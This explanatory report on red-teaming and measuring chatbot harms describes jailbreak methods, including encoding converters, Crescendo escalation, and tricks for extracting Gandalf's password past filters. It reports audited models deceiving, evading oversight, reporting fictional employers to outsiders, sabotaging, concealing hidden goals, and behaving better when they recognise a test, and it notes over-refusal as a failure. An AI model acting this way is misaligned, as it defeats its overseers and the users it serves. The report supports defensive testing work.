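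garak is therefore closer to a ready-made inspection, while PyRIT is a set of parts for building one. Testing the dosage question would be a natural job for PyRIT, because the team can supply its own seeds and its own rule for a safe dose. garak is better suited to a broad first check for weaknesses that affect many models. The two overlap, and PyRIT has borrowed from garak, including a converter that asks a model to decode an encoded prompt.

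| | PyRIT | AI Red Teaming Agent | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tool | Toolkit for building tests | Hosted service that uses PyRIT | Scanner with ready-made probes |
| Release | 1.1.0, September 2026 | Launched in April 2025; tests for AI agents added in preview that November | 0.17.0, September 2026 |
| Scope | Harms the team defines, in text, images, audio, video and files | Four categories of harmful text, plus risks specific to AI agents | Jailbreaks, data leakage, prompt injection, misinformation, toxic text and other weaknesses |
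| Main source of probes | The team, with the help of PyRIT's datasets | Microsoft's seed prompts | garak's built-in collection |

Microsoft's download page, *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, lists 1.1.0 as the latest version. *PyRIT Assess* dates that release to 4 September 2026, six weeks after version 1.0.0, which renamed several components and changed how PyRIT stores conversations. Teams with older scripts and results have to convert them before they can continue a series of tests. The garak version comes from *Garak Evaluar*, a review by the same consultancy, which recommends adding tests for the product's subject area before deciding whether to release it.

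Microsoft (2025) added tests for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. The tests cover leaks of sensitive data, prohibited actions and failures to follow the assigned task.

### Garbled variants, duplicates and false alarms

Some converters destroy the meaning of a prompt. One in Microsoft's documentation keeps only the first letter of each word, turning the request about cutting down a tree into "t m h t c d a t". If the target replies that it doesn't understand, the judge will probably record an unsuccessful attack, even though the target never received an intelligible request.

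Enough of these variants can noticeably lower the attack success rate. Suppose 3 of the 12 conversions garble the prompt, so that 1,200 of the 4,800 responses have no real chance of counting as failures. If 20 percent of the remaining 3,600 responses are harmful, the overall rate will be 15 percent, and the chatbot will seem safer because the team chose bad converters.

Smaller changes are harder to notice. A language model might rephrase "toddler" as "child", which changes the correct dose, or drop the child's weight. A mistranslation of the reply could turn a teaspoon into a tablespoon, and the judge would then attribute the converter's error to the chatbot. Since PyRIT stores each prompt before and after conversion, a person can compare a sample of the pairs before the full run. A Spanish speaker should check the Spanish pairs.

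Other variants keep the meaning but add little. A converter could rephrase the pharmacist's question in a hundred ways that differ only in word order. The encodings overlap too. Microsoft's list for the hosted agent includes the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, ROT13, which is a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, and Atbash, which reverses the alphabet. A model might decode one of these and not another, but all three mostly test whether a simple letter substitution gets past the safeguards. Including them all triples the weight of that weakness in the overall rate.

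Removing near-duplicates takes some judgement. "How much should I give my toddler?" and "What is the maximum for my toddler?" look alike, but the second may lead the chatbot to give a higher figure. The team can run both and group them in the results, which keeps the detail without counting the same weakness twice.

Converters don't reliably fill gaps in the seeds. If the pharmacist wrote 40 questions about tablets and syrups, the variants would also be about tablets and syrups, and might never mention a medicated patch or a herbal remedy. Translating the questions would not add the medicines that parents in other countries use. The solution is to have people with other backgrounds write new seeds. Several people writing ten each will probably cover more topics than one person writing 40, although their ideas may overlap.

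Automated judges also raise false alarms. The evaluator that checks AI agents for leaked data looks for text in the format of sensitive information, even if the model made it up. It would therefore count an invented bank account number as a leak. That may be a sensible warning, but it does not prove that the agent has exposed a customer's account.

Microsoft recommends reviewing the agent's results before acting on them, because a language model scores the responses and can produce false positives. If 4,800 responses were all harmless and the scoring model wrongly flagged 2 percent, a person would have 96 false alarms to clear. *PyRIT Assess* advises against letting an automated score block a software release by itself, since the score may change on the next run. It suggests running the tests overnight or before a release and having a security engineer review the findings.

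PyRIT allows for this kind of review. A person can edit an attack prompt before PyRIT sends it and decide the final score afterwards, according to Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, the notes to a podcast episode about the tool. For the medicine chatbot, a pharmacist should check the flagged doses and a random sample of the responses the judge passed, because any dangerous doses the judge missed will be among the latter.

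## Attacker models that search for new failures

Converters change a prompt's wording or form without using the target's responses. An attacker model is a language model instructed or trained to write probes against the target. It reads each response before writing the next probe, so it can try something else after a refusal, as a human tester would. Developers use attacker models to look for failures that nobody has written into a seed prompt.

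### How the loop works

The attacker proposes a probe, the target responds, and a judge scores the response. The attacker then uses the response and the score to revise its approach. A person sets the objective, the maximum number of attempts and the score at which the search stops.

```
history = empty list
repeat at most BUDGET times:
    probe    = attacker(objective, history)
    response = target(probe)
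    score    = judge(objective, response)
    add probe, response and score to history
    if score >= THRESHOLD:
        stop and report the failure
report that BUDGET attempts produced no failure
```

For the medicine chatbot, the objective might again be to make it state an overdose for a toddler. Suppose the attacker starts with a plain question and the chatbot tells it to ask a doctor. The attacker might next say the surgery is closed, and then ask the chatbot to check a dose the parent has already worked out. The search ends when the judge finds a stated dose above the limit.

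An attacker model's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts it is allowed, because a rare failure is more likely to appear in 20 attempts than in five. The rate therefore means little unless the report also gives that number.

In the simplest version, the attacker's parameters never change. Everything it has learned about the target is in the history, which is cleared before the next objective. PyRIT includes several published methods of this kind. Tree of Attacks with Pruning tries several revisions at once and drops the weak ones, while Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually.

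Escalation works on many models but not all. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six open-source models in five-round conversations with an attacker, starting from 2,000 test questions. The average safety score fell with every round for four of the models. For the other two, it fell at first, then recovered.

### The Gandalf test

Microsoft tried PyRIT's version of the loop on Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera in which the player has to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. The game has ten levels, and later levels have stronger instructions, block lists and filters. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) report in *PyRIT* that GPT-4o, used as the attacker, extracted the passwords for levels 1 to 4.

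One conversation at level 1 shows the attacker adapting. Its only instructions were to obtain the password without asking for it directly. It asked how the chatbot protected sensitive data, then how users recovered a lost password, then what made a good password. In its third reply, the chatbot gave the password without being asked for it. Gandalf keeps no record of earlier messages, so the first two questions could not have influenced that reply. Either the third question was better or the chatbot happened to fail on that run.

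In most of the published conversations, however, a person had already supplied the trick, and GPT-4o, the attacker, only had to turn it into convincing prose. Its instructions were to pose as an ally in distress and have the chatbot write the word with extra characters between the letters, which can get a password past a simple filter.

The judge also recorded successes when the chatbot had not given the exact password. At level 1, the password was COCOLOCO, but the judge accepted "COLOLOCO". In a level 2 conversation, it accepted a list of the password's letters that left out a repeated letter and didn't give their order. A player could probably guess the password from either response.

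The test shows that an attacker model can adapt on a toy task, which used the easiest levels of a game and had an answer that anyone could check by typing it in. The judge made mistakes even on this task, and most harms are harder to verify.

### Why an attacker repeats one trick

A developer can also train the attacker, so that it carries what it has learned from one conversation to the next. Zhang and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate the human side of attacks that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, whereas a chatbot is normally trained on the assistant's side. They then had it propose several messages in each round, kept the one that drew the worst response, and trained it further on the messages they kept.

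Reinforcement learning goes further by training the attacker with the judge's score as a reward, which makes high-scoring probes more likely. Most later methods build on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez and colleagues. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning tends to send nearly the same probe repeatedly.

This happens because training on success alone maximises the average of *S*(*p*), the judge's score from 0 to 1 for the response to probe *p*. Suppose the attacker has three tricks that work 95, 90 and 60 percent of the time. Using them equally gives an average of about 82 percent, while using only the best one gives 95 percent. The attacker maximises its reward by abandoning the other two, although the developer would want to know about all three.

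The usual remedy is to add a reward for novelty:

maximise the average of *S*(*p*) + λ·*N*(*p*, *H*)

*H* is the set of earlier probes, and *N* runs from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for something completely different. The weight λ sets how much novelty adds to the reward. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the attacker has already used its best trick. Repeating it gives a reward of 0.95. If the 60 percent trick has a novelty of 0.8, its reward is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the attacker switches. With λ at 0.2, the reward for switching would be only 0.76, so the attacker would keep repeating its best trick. Too high a weight rewards useless variety. With λ at 1, a completely new probe that never works would get 1.0, more than a repeat of the best trick.

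In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) avoid this last problem by multiplying the rewards instead of adding them, so a probe that fails gets almost no reward, however new it is. They also penalise length, because the attacker model had learned to make its probes look more varied by padding them with arbitrary text.

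A method developed at OpenAI separates what the attacker tries to achieve from how it does so. A language model first writes a long list of varied goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones. In one version, only differences in style count as novel, so asking for satirical articles about two different crimes would add little reward because both requests use the same trick.

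Models about the size of GPT-3.5 attacked GPT-4 Turbo, using 654 goals that were not in their training data. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal. Higher diversity scores mean the probes were less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
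| Earlier novelty method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Assigned goals and example attacks | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with novelty across attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with novelty of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training the attacker on success alone produced attacks that nearly always worked but had almost no variety. The full method's attacks worked somewhat less often but were much more varied, a tradeoff that usually suits a developer looking for failures to fix.

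The success rates in the table count any response that a general content filter flagged as unsafe, even if it missed the attacker's assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only responses that met the goal, success fell to 15 percent for the attacker with goals and examples, and to 3 percent for those also rewarded for novelty. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the filter and ignore their assigned goals. The diversity scores are also imperfect, since probes from the earlier novelty method still looked fairly uniform to human readers.

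The results for prompt injection are more convincing because the test written for each goal was the only measure of success. Training raised the success rate from 2 percent to between 32 and 42 percent, with almost no loss of overall diversity.

Another approach builds variety into the search itself. The developer divides attacks into cells, such as one for each combination of harm and style, and the program keeps the best attack it has found for each cell. It makes new attacks by altering the stored ones. A strong attack can then fill its own cell without displacing attacks in the others. *DiveR-CT* (2024) criticizes a leading method of this type for needing human-written attacks to get started, and reports that novelty rewards of the earlier kind lose their effect as training goes on.

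### HarmBench and the comparison of attackers

By 2024 researchers had published many attack methods, but it was hard to tell which worked best because papers tested them differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. It also found that changing the maximum length of the target's response could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent.

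HarmBench fixes the response length at 512 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and supplies 510 harmful behaviours for attackers to elicit. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method produces *N* probes, and the success rate is

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(response to probe *i*, *y*)

where *c* is 1 if a classifier finds the behaviour in the response and 0 if not. Mazeika and colleagues require attackers and defenders to leave 410 of the behaviours out of their development work, so that nobody can tune a method to the test.

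HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack worked well against every target, no defence held against every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. So a developer who tries one attack and finds no failures has learned little about whether other attacks would succeed. HarmBench records only the target's most probable response to each prompt. This makes comparisons easier to repeat, but it misses some failures because deployed chatbots usually vary their responses.

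### Auditing agents

Since 2025, developers have used attacker models that build a whole situation around the target. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes one such tool, which is free. A researcher writes a seed instruction of a few sentences, for example asking for a scenario in which a hospital's AI system discovers that managers will shut it down if it recommends expensive treatments. An attacker model, called the auditor, then writes the target's system message, plays the people involved, and invents tools and files for the target to use. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

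These tools mostly look for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user, for example by deceiving them. Petri's judge scores each conversation on 36 dimensions. Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 target models, with five models taking turns as auditor and as judge. This gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target.

The runs elicited deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Some models also tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders. In follow-up tests, they sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly playing a role in what they took to be a story.

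Artificial situations are a serious problem for this method, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Petri's simulated users, for example, wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real people do. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a classifier that checks the auditor's moves and flags implausible ones for rewriting. Together with more realistic seed instructions, this reduced the rate of apparent test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. However, the opportunities for bad behaviour in the more realistic scenarios were so well hidden that some targets overlooked them, so a low score may mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

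Other projects base their tests more closely on real use. Anthropic says an addition to Petri's third version runs tests with a product's actual system message and surrounding software. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its tests from transcripts of real coding sessions, so the auditor has less to invent.

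*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing automated auditors make targets look safer than they are, because they either refuse to play users who want to cause a catastrophe or fail to get harmful results. Beutel and colleagues avoided refusals by starting from a model without safety training.

Researchers test auditing agents by giving them models with known faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

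### New routes and new harms

Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that PyRIT helps red teamers identify "novel harms", but neither of their two experiments shows it doing so. In the Gandalf test a person set the goal, and the tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models covered 15 known categories of harm. An attacker model that gets a forbidden answer by an unexpected method has found a new way to elicit a known harm.

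Most of the other work is similar. HarmBench contains 510 behaviours that several of its creators wrote by hand, guided by a summary of four companies' usage policies. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write goals, starting from examples or an existing set of attacks that people supplied. Zhang and colleagues chose eight broad categories of risk and used GPT-4 to help divide them into 2,255 specific descriptors, from which they produced about 128,000 test questions. GPT-4 was useful for this because it was good at listing similar ideas within a topic.

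In *Petri* (October 2025), Anthropic found models at the time "poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch" and wanted people to supply the hypotheses. Models have improved since, but practice has not obviously changed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as auditor and judge in 1,500 audits for each training method it tested, and these audits covered only 15 failure modes that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

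Some attacker models search for the circumstances in which a target model breaks a known rule. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) starts from a human-written description of how a model should behave and searches for categories of ordinary questions that lead it to behave otherwise. A category might combine a language with a subject. For the medicine chatbot, such a search might reveal that it gives adult doses when a grandparent asks in Spanish, even if nobody had suspected that combination.

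*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic in July 2025, describes the best-documented exception to the pattern. One of its agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything concerning rather than testing for a particular behaviour. It uncovered seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, though implanted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The agent also helped uncover a behaviour that nobody had implanted, Claude Opus 4's tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state, although this is more an oddity than a clear harm.

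A second agent in the same project had to find a hidden goal in a model trained to conceal it. On its own, it succeeded 13 percent of the time, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The agent could also search the training data and examine the model's internal workings, which most outside testers can't do.

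Even in the open-ended search, people had to read many possibly concerning conversations to decide which ones mattered. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods, reduces this reading by having a judge look for bizarre as well as concerning responses. In one set-up, Petri produces about 318 conversations per model, and the judge's scores select 50 for an investigating agent. A strange response can then reach the agent even if it fits no category of harm.

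The judge still has to flag the strange behavior. If its instructions mention only doses, it may give a low score to a conversation in which the medicine chatbot approves the unsafe combination of medicines. The transcript would then contain the new harm, but nobody would discover it unless someone like the pharmacist happened to read it.

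## Systematic measurement of how often failures occur

The company behind the medicine chatbot now has the pharmacist's transcript, thousands of variants of her question, and conversations in which an attacker model got the chatbot to recommend an overdose. It can't tell from these how often a parent would get a dangerous answer. To estimate that, the team has to decide what counts as a failure, which users and situations to represent, and how to score the responses.

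### From a harm to signs that someone can count

"Dangerous medical advice" is too vague to count. One reviewer might count only answers that recommend an overdose, while another might count any answer that fails to mention a doctor. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI face the same difficulty as social scientists who measure democracy or media bias, and they adapt a four-level framework from political science.

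The first level is the *background concept*, which covers everything people mean by a term. The team narrows it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition that connects the harm to things an observer can see. The team then uses that definition to build *measurement instruments*, such as scoring rules, classifiers and instructions for annotators. Applying the instruments to a set of responses produces numbers, which are the *measurements*.

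The paper's example is text that demeans social groups. The team first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then uses research in social psychology and sociolinguistics to find patterns to look for, including comparisons of a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that counts how many times the pattern occurs in a response. The sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text in that response.

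For the medicine chatbot, the indicators might be a single dose above the leaflet's limit for the child's age, a daily total above the limit, doses given too close together, and a medicine the leaflet rules out at that age. To calculate a failure rate, the team could count a response as a failure if any of the four is present.

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often build an instrument to measure a loose concept without first defining it precisely. Two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from general definitions and leave crowdworkers to decide the details. The workers may disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, which makes it unclear exactly what the score measures. A written definition also lets more people take part. A parent could point out that the definition omits the gap between doses, but would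 be unlikely to notice the same omission in a classifier's code.

Small choices in how a failure is defined can change the measured failure rate. A team measuring whether a model repeats its training data has to decide how long a copied passage must be to count. A 30-token minimum includes every passage that a 50-token minimum would, and probably others too.

### Templates and simulated users

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft, gives an early full account of the rest of the pipeline. Experts in each harm write *persona templates*, which are instructions for playing a user, with gaps for details such as the user's name and the topic. A program fills the gaps from a list of parameters, and a language model follows the completed instructions to hold a conversation with the target. In one template, the simulated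 user mentions having read about a topic and asks a search chatbot for more information. The sample topics include a football schedule and a 2007 pickup truck.

A simulated user is more useful than a recording when the conversation has several turns. People respond to what the system has just told them, so messages recorded with one chatbot may make no sense as replies to another. Wallach and colleagues say this is why a team can't simply replay an older product's conversations to estimate how a new one will perform.

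But a simulated user may not behave like a person. Magooda and colleagues warn that the model playing the user may fail to reproduce how some groups write, in which case the test will underestimate the harm to those groups. Suppose the model playing a grandmother always mentions the child's weight. The engineer has already found that the overdose disappears when the user gives the weight, so the test would make the chatbot look safer than it is for real grandmothers, who may not think to mention it.

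### Scoring the conversations and checking the judge

A language model also acts as the judge. The experts give it guidelines containing a definition of the harm, some scored examples and a *defect definition*, which sets the line between acceptable and failing responses. If the guidelines rate violence from 1 to 10, for instance, the team might count everything from 7 upwards as a defect. The result is a defect rate:

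defect rate = conversations that meet the defect definition / all conversations scored

The judge can give the same conversation different scores on different runs. Magooda and colleagues therefore repeat the scoring, for example five or seven times, and take the majority value.

The judge, GPT-4, was tested on groundedness, meaning whether an answer keeps to the information in the documents supplied with the question. The simulated user asked questions, the target received files and an instruction to answer only from them, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (not grounded) to 5 (fully grounded). People rated 266 examples on the same scale. GPT-4's score matched the human label in 60 percent of cases, was within one point in 80.5 percent and was within two points in 93.6 percent.

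The figures for agreement within one point and within two points are less impressive than they look. Two raters scoring at random would agree that closely 52 percent and 76 percent of the time, respectively, and a judge that gave every answer a 3 would be within two points of every human label. The 60 percent exact agreement is well above the 20 percent that random scores would produce, but Magooda and colleagues did not measure how often two people agreed, so it is hard to know how much better a judge could do.

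The guidelines also have a problem that may not show up in agreement figures. Under them, GPT-4 should give a 1 if the files contradict the answer and an intermediate score if the files don't show whether it is correct. An invented detail that the files neither support nor contradict could therefore get a 3, even though the test is meant to catch such ungrounded claims.

A Microsoft transparency note describes a similar check on the safety evaluations the company sells through Foundry. People and an automated annotator each labelled 500 short English texts per risk on a scale from 0 to 7. Their labels matched well for sexual content and self-harm, and less well for violence and for hateful or unfair content, though the note gives no percentages. Microsoft attributes this partly to the length and complexity of some guidelines. The people and the annotator also used versions of the guidelines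 that had diverged, most of all for hate. A team that keeps such human labels can later use them to correct its measured failure rate for the automated annotator's mistakes.

### What a defect rate can be compared with

Magooda and colleagues used the pipeline to compare three models, which they did not name. GPT-4 played the user and also judged the conversations.

| Defect rate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
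|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Protected song lyrics | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Protected text from books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Leaked hidden guidelines | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

Models 2 and 3 seem to be the better choice for products, although Model 1 had half their defect rate for books, which might matter more to a publisher. Models 2 and 3 had identical defect rates for songs, books and news. Magooda and colleagues say this may mean the tests are too coarse to tell the two models apart.

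The templates steered the simulated users towards topics related to the harm, so a rate of 17 percent for violent content does not mean that one in six real conversations with these models would contain it. A rate of zero means only that the model passed every test in the set. Magooda and colleagues call all their rates relative. The rates can be used to compare two models on the same tests, or to check whether a fix helped.

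### A thousand conversations about medicines

Suppose the medicine company chooses 8 types of user, 25 medicines and 5 forms of question, such as asking for a dose directly or asking the chatbot to confirm one. One conversation for each combination gives 8 × 25 × 5 = 1,000 conversations, with 125 for each type of user. The judge finds 23 failures, so the overall rate is 2.3 percent, but the rate varies widely between groups.

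| Type of user | Failures in 125 conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parent writing in Spanish | 15 | 12.0% |
| Grandparent | 3 | 2.4% |
| Babysitter | 2 | 1.6% |
| First-time parent | 1 | 0.8% |
| Parent of a child with a long-term illness | 1 | 0.8% |
| Teenage brother or sister | 1 | 0.8% |
| Parent of several children | 0 | 0% |
| School nurse | 0 | 0% |

Parents who write in Spanish account for 15 of the 23 failures. The other seven groups together have 8 failures in 875 conversations, or 0.9 percent, which is too few to tell us much about differences among those groups. If the team reported only the overall rate, a manager might think every user faced a small risk and miss the much larger risk to parents who write in Spanish.

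The team can also break the results down by medicine. If all 15 failures came from three medicines, with the chatbot failing on all five forms of the question for each, the engineers might check whether it has Spanish leaflets for those medicines. If the failures came from 15 different medicines, the problem is more likely to be in how the chatbot handles Spanish in general.

The 2.3 percent also depends on giving each type of user an equal share of the tests. If parents writing in Spanish made up 30 percent of real users, and the others kept their relative shares, the same chatbot would have an expected failure rate of 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 0.9%, or about 4.2 percent. If these parents made up only 4 percent, the rate would be about 1.4 percent.

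### Ordinary users and attackers

The largest difference between populations is often between people who use the product normally and people who attack it. Suppose the chatbot fails in 1 percent of ordinary conversations, attacks succeed 20 percent of the time and attacks make up 0.5 percent of traffic. The overall failure rate is then

0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 20% = 1.095%

or about 1.1 percent. A report based only on attacks would give 20 percent, about 18 times the overall rate. It would be accurate for attackers and badly misleading for parents.

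The overall rate can mislead too. Halving the success rate of attacks would lower the overall rate only from 1.1 to about 1.0 percent, while halving ordinary failures would lower it to 0.6 percent. A developer who watched only this number might neglect attacks, even though a successful attack could cause much worse harm than an ordinary mistake. The overall rate would also rise to 1.95 percent if attacks grew to 5 percent of traffic, even if the chatbot had not changed. It is safer to report the success rate of attacks and the rate of ordinary failures separately, with an estimate of how common attacks are.

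Microsoft warns that runs of its AI Red Teaming Agent represent only adversarial users. Some of the data is also synthetic and does not match real-world distributions. The attack success rate on the agent's score card applies only to the second half of the calculation above, and only for attacks like the ones the agent ran.

Wallach and colleagues advise choosing the population according to the reason for measuring. A team that wants to know what a typical user will encounter should sample typical use, while a team designing safeguards may learn more from attacks. Once a product is in use, its developer can randomly sample real conversations over some period, and the failure rate will apply to later periods if people keep using the product in much the same way. Before release, the team has to simulate conversations and needs evidence that its simulated users resemble real ones.

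### From a written policy to a test

Each new harm needs its own definition, templates and guidelines, which experts had to write for the 2023 pipeline. Microsoft has since automated part of that work. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft describes an internal framework that turns a definition of a risk into a systematized concept, generates test questions for that concept, labels the responses and calculates the metrics, with input from policy and subject experts. The framework builds on the social-science approach of Wallach and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2023 paper.

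In June, Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), a free, open-source tool based on the same research. As Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* explains, a developer first describes in ordinary language what the system should and should not do. ASSERT expands this into a detailed list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which the developer and policy experts can edit before anything else runs. It then generates test cases, including both innocent requests and attacks, across conditions the developer has named, such as types of user or kinds of request. It runs the cases on the system and records the results. A judge then scores each case, cites the rule it applied and identifies the part of the conversation that decided the verdict.

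For the medicine chatbot, the written policy should cover refusals as well as overdoses. A chatbot that refused every question would never state an overdose, but it would be useless to a parent with a feverish child. In Microsoft's example, a travel-planning assistant refused too much in 40 percent of cases and broke a policy in 60 percent. Adding these together would hide that the assistant failed in opposite directions. The percentages come from only five scenarios, so they illustrate the format of the results but are weak evidence about the assistant.

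Microsoft tested ASSERT on five subjects, including flattery and unsafe health guidance, with three target models. ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as an in-house method that generated tests more directly from the same written text. It also produced more than four times the separation between stronger and weaker systems, and about half as many cases on which every model behaved the same way. In a separate check, the judges typically agreed with people in 80 to 90 percent of cases, and people agreed with one another about 90 percent of the time. These results are promising, but Microsoft ran the studies itself and the article does not describe the baseline method in any detail.

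Automated testing still needs a good definition. Microsoft acknowledges that a vague policy leads to vague tests, simulated conversations can miss failures that appear only in real use, and judges can be unreliable where a rule is subtle or specialised. If the company's policy were only that the chatbot should "be careful with medicines", ASSERT would have to infer what that meant, and the pharmacist would have to correct its interpretation.

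### AILuminate, a shared benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, created AILuminate to compare products with one another, which a test built for one product can't do. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime and weapons to privacy and specialised advice.

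MLCommons has two sets of 12,000 English prompts, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret and uses it for the official grades. If the official prompts were public, a developer could train a model to answer them safely without making it safer in general. MLCommons also keeps the details of its judge secret. The judge combines several language models so that the result does not depend on the biases of one company's model.

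The prompts represent malicious or vulnerable users, who are either naive and ask for harmful material outright, or knowledgeable and try simple tricks such as claiming to be a safety researcher. They don't represent ordinary users or expert attackers who adapt to each response, so the results don't estimate either of the rates in the calculation about traffic.

A system's score is the percentage of its responses that break the rules. The top grade, Excellent, requires a score of 0.1 percent or less, which allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 responses. The other four grades depend on how the score compares with a reference, for which MLCommons uses the second-lowest score among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system gets Very Good if its score is no more than half the reference, Good if it is up to 1.5 times the reference, Fair if it is less than three times,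 and Poor if it is three times or more.

This keeps the standard in line with what is achievable, but a grade can change when the system does not. If the reference score is 4 percent, a system that scores 2 percent is Very Good. If better small models later lower the reference to 2 percent, the same system is only Good. A buyer comparing grades from different years would also need the underlying percentages.

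Version 1.0 sends each system one prompt at a time and evaluates one response, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over a conversation. MLCommons has since added a benchmark for jailbreaks that covers both text and images, and has groups working on tests for AI agents.

### Whether the test measures the harm it names

The medicine chatbot could do well on AILuminate's category for specialised advice and still recommend an adult dose for a toddler. Under the benchmark's rules, a response with medical advice is acceptable if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Annotators must not judge whether the advice is correct, and Ghosh and colleagues state that the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice. This rule is sensible for a test that has to apply to every chatbot, because checking for a disclaimer is far easier than checking medical advice.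 But a reader who saw a good grade for "health" advice would probably assume that the advice was accurate.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can lack it even if the judge applies the rules perfectly and gets the same result every time. Wallach and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. The simplest is *face validity*, which is whether the definition and the test look reasonable to a reader. *Content validity* requires a closer look at whether the definition covers the important parts of the harm. During a real evaluation, the team behind the demeaning-text example found that it had left out being called "inspirational", a pattern that matters to people with disabilities.

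Comparing scores with other measurements also provides evidence of validity. Scores should be similar to those from a trusted test of the same harm (*convergent validity*) and should not closely track measurements of unrelated things (*discriminant validity*). Some tests of mathematical reasoning fall short on discriminant validity because models do better on problems whose numbers appear often in their training data. The medicine team could check whether the overdose score mostly rises and falls with response length. If it does, the judge may be reacting to length.

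The team can also test whether the scores fit what people already know about the harm (*hypothesis validity*) and whether they predict outcomes outside the test (*predictive validity*). If pharmacists know that parents often confuse two strengths of the same syrup, questions about those syrups should produce more failures. After release, the medicines with the highest failure rates should receive the most complaints about doses.

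The last kind of evidence, *consequential validity*, concerns the effects of using the test. If the company rewarded its engineers for a low overdose rate, they might make the chatbot refuse all questions about doses, and some parents would then guess the dose.

Wallach and colleagues argue that the standard of evidence for a test should rise with the stakes. They report a common objection that existing tests have flaws but more or less work, and everyone uses them. That may be good enough for ranking research models, but it is a poor defence of a number that a company uses to decide whether parents can rely on a chatbot. Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody has a definite rule for when a test is valid enough, and their framework is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that none remain.

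### Harms outside the definition

Each of the 1,000 conversations in the medicine test covers only one medicine, so the test would miss the unsafe combination of medicines. The team could add pairs. The 25 medicines form 300 pairs, and combining these with 8 types of user and 5 forms of question would give 12,000 conversations. Software could run that many, but someone would first have to think of testing pairs.

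A fixed test also underestimates attackers who adapt their prompts. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that adapted its jailbreak prompts to the target. The prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. A benchmark that always sends the same prompts would have recorded a rate close to 8 percent.

Some harms do not appear in any single conversation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an unhealthy relationship between a user and a chatbot, which may take a long time to develop. Fewer than 6 percent of the evaluations of generative AI published by December 2023 considered how people and systems interact. Measuring even a harm that is visible in the output may require other kinds of evidence. A test of a chatbot's responses can check only whether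 a statement is false, but to measure misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues would also study whether people believe the statement and trace how it spreads.

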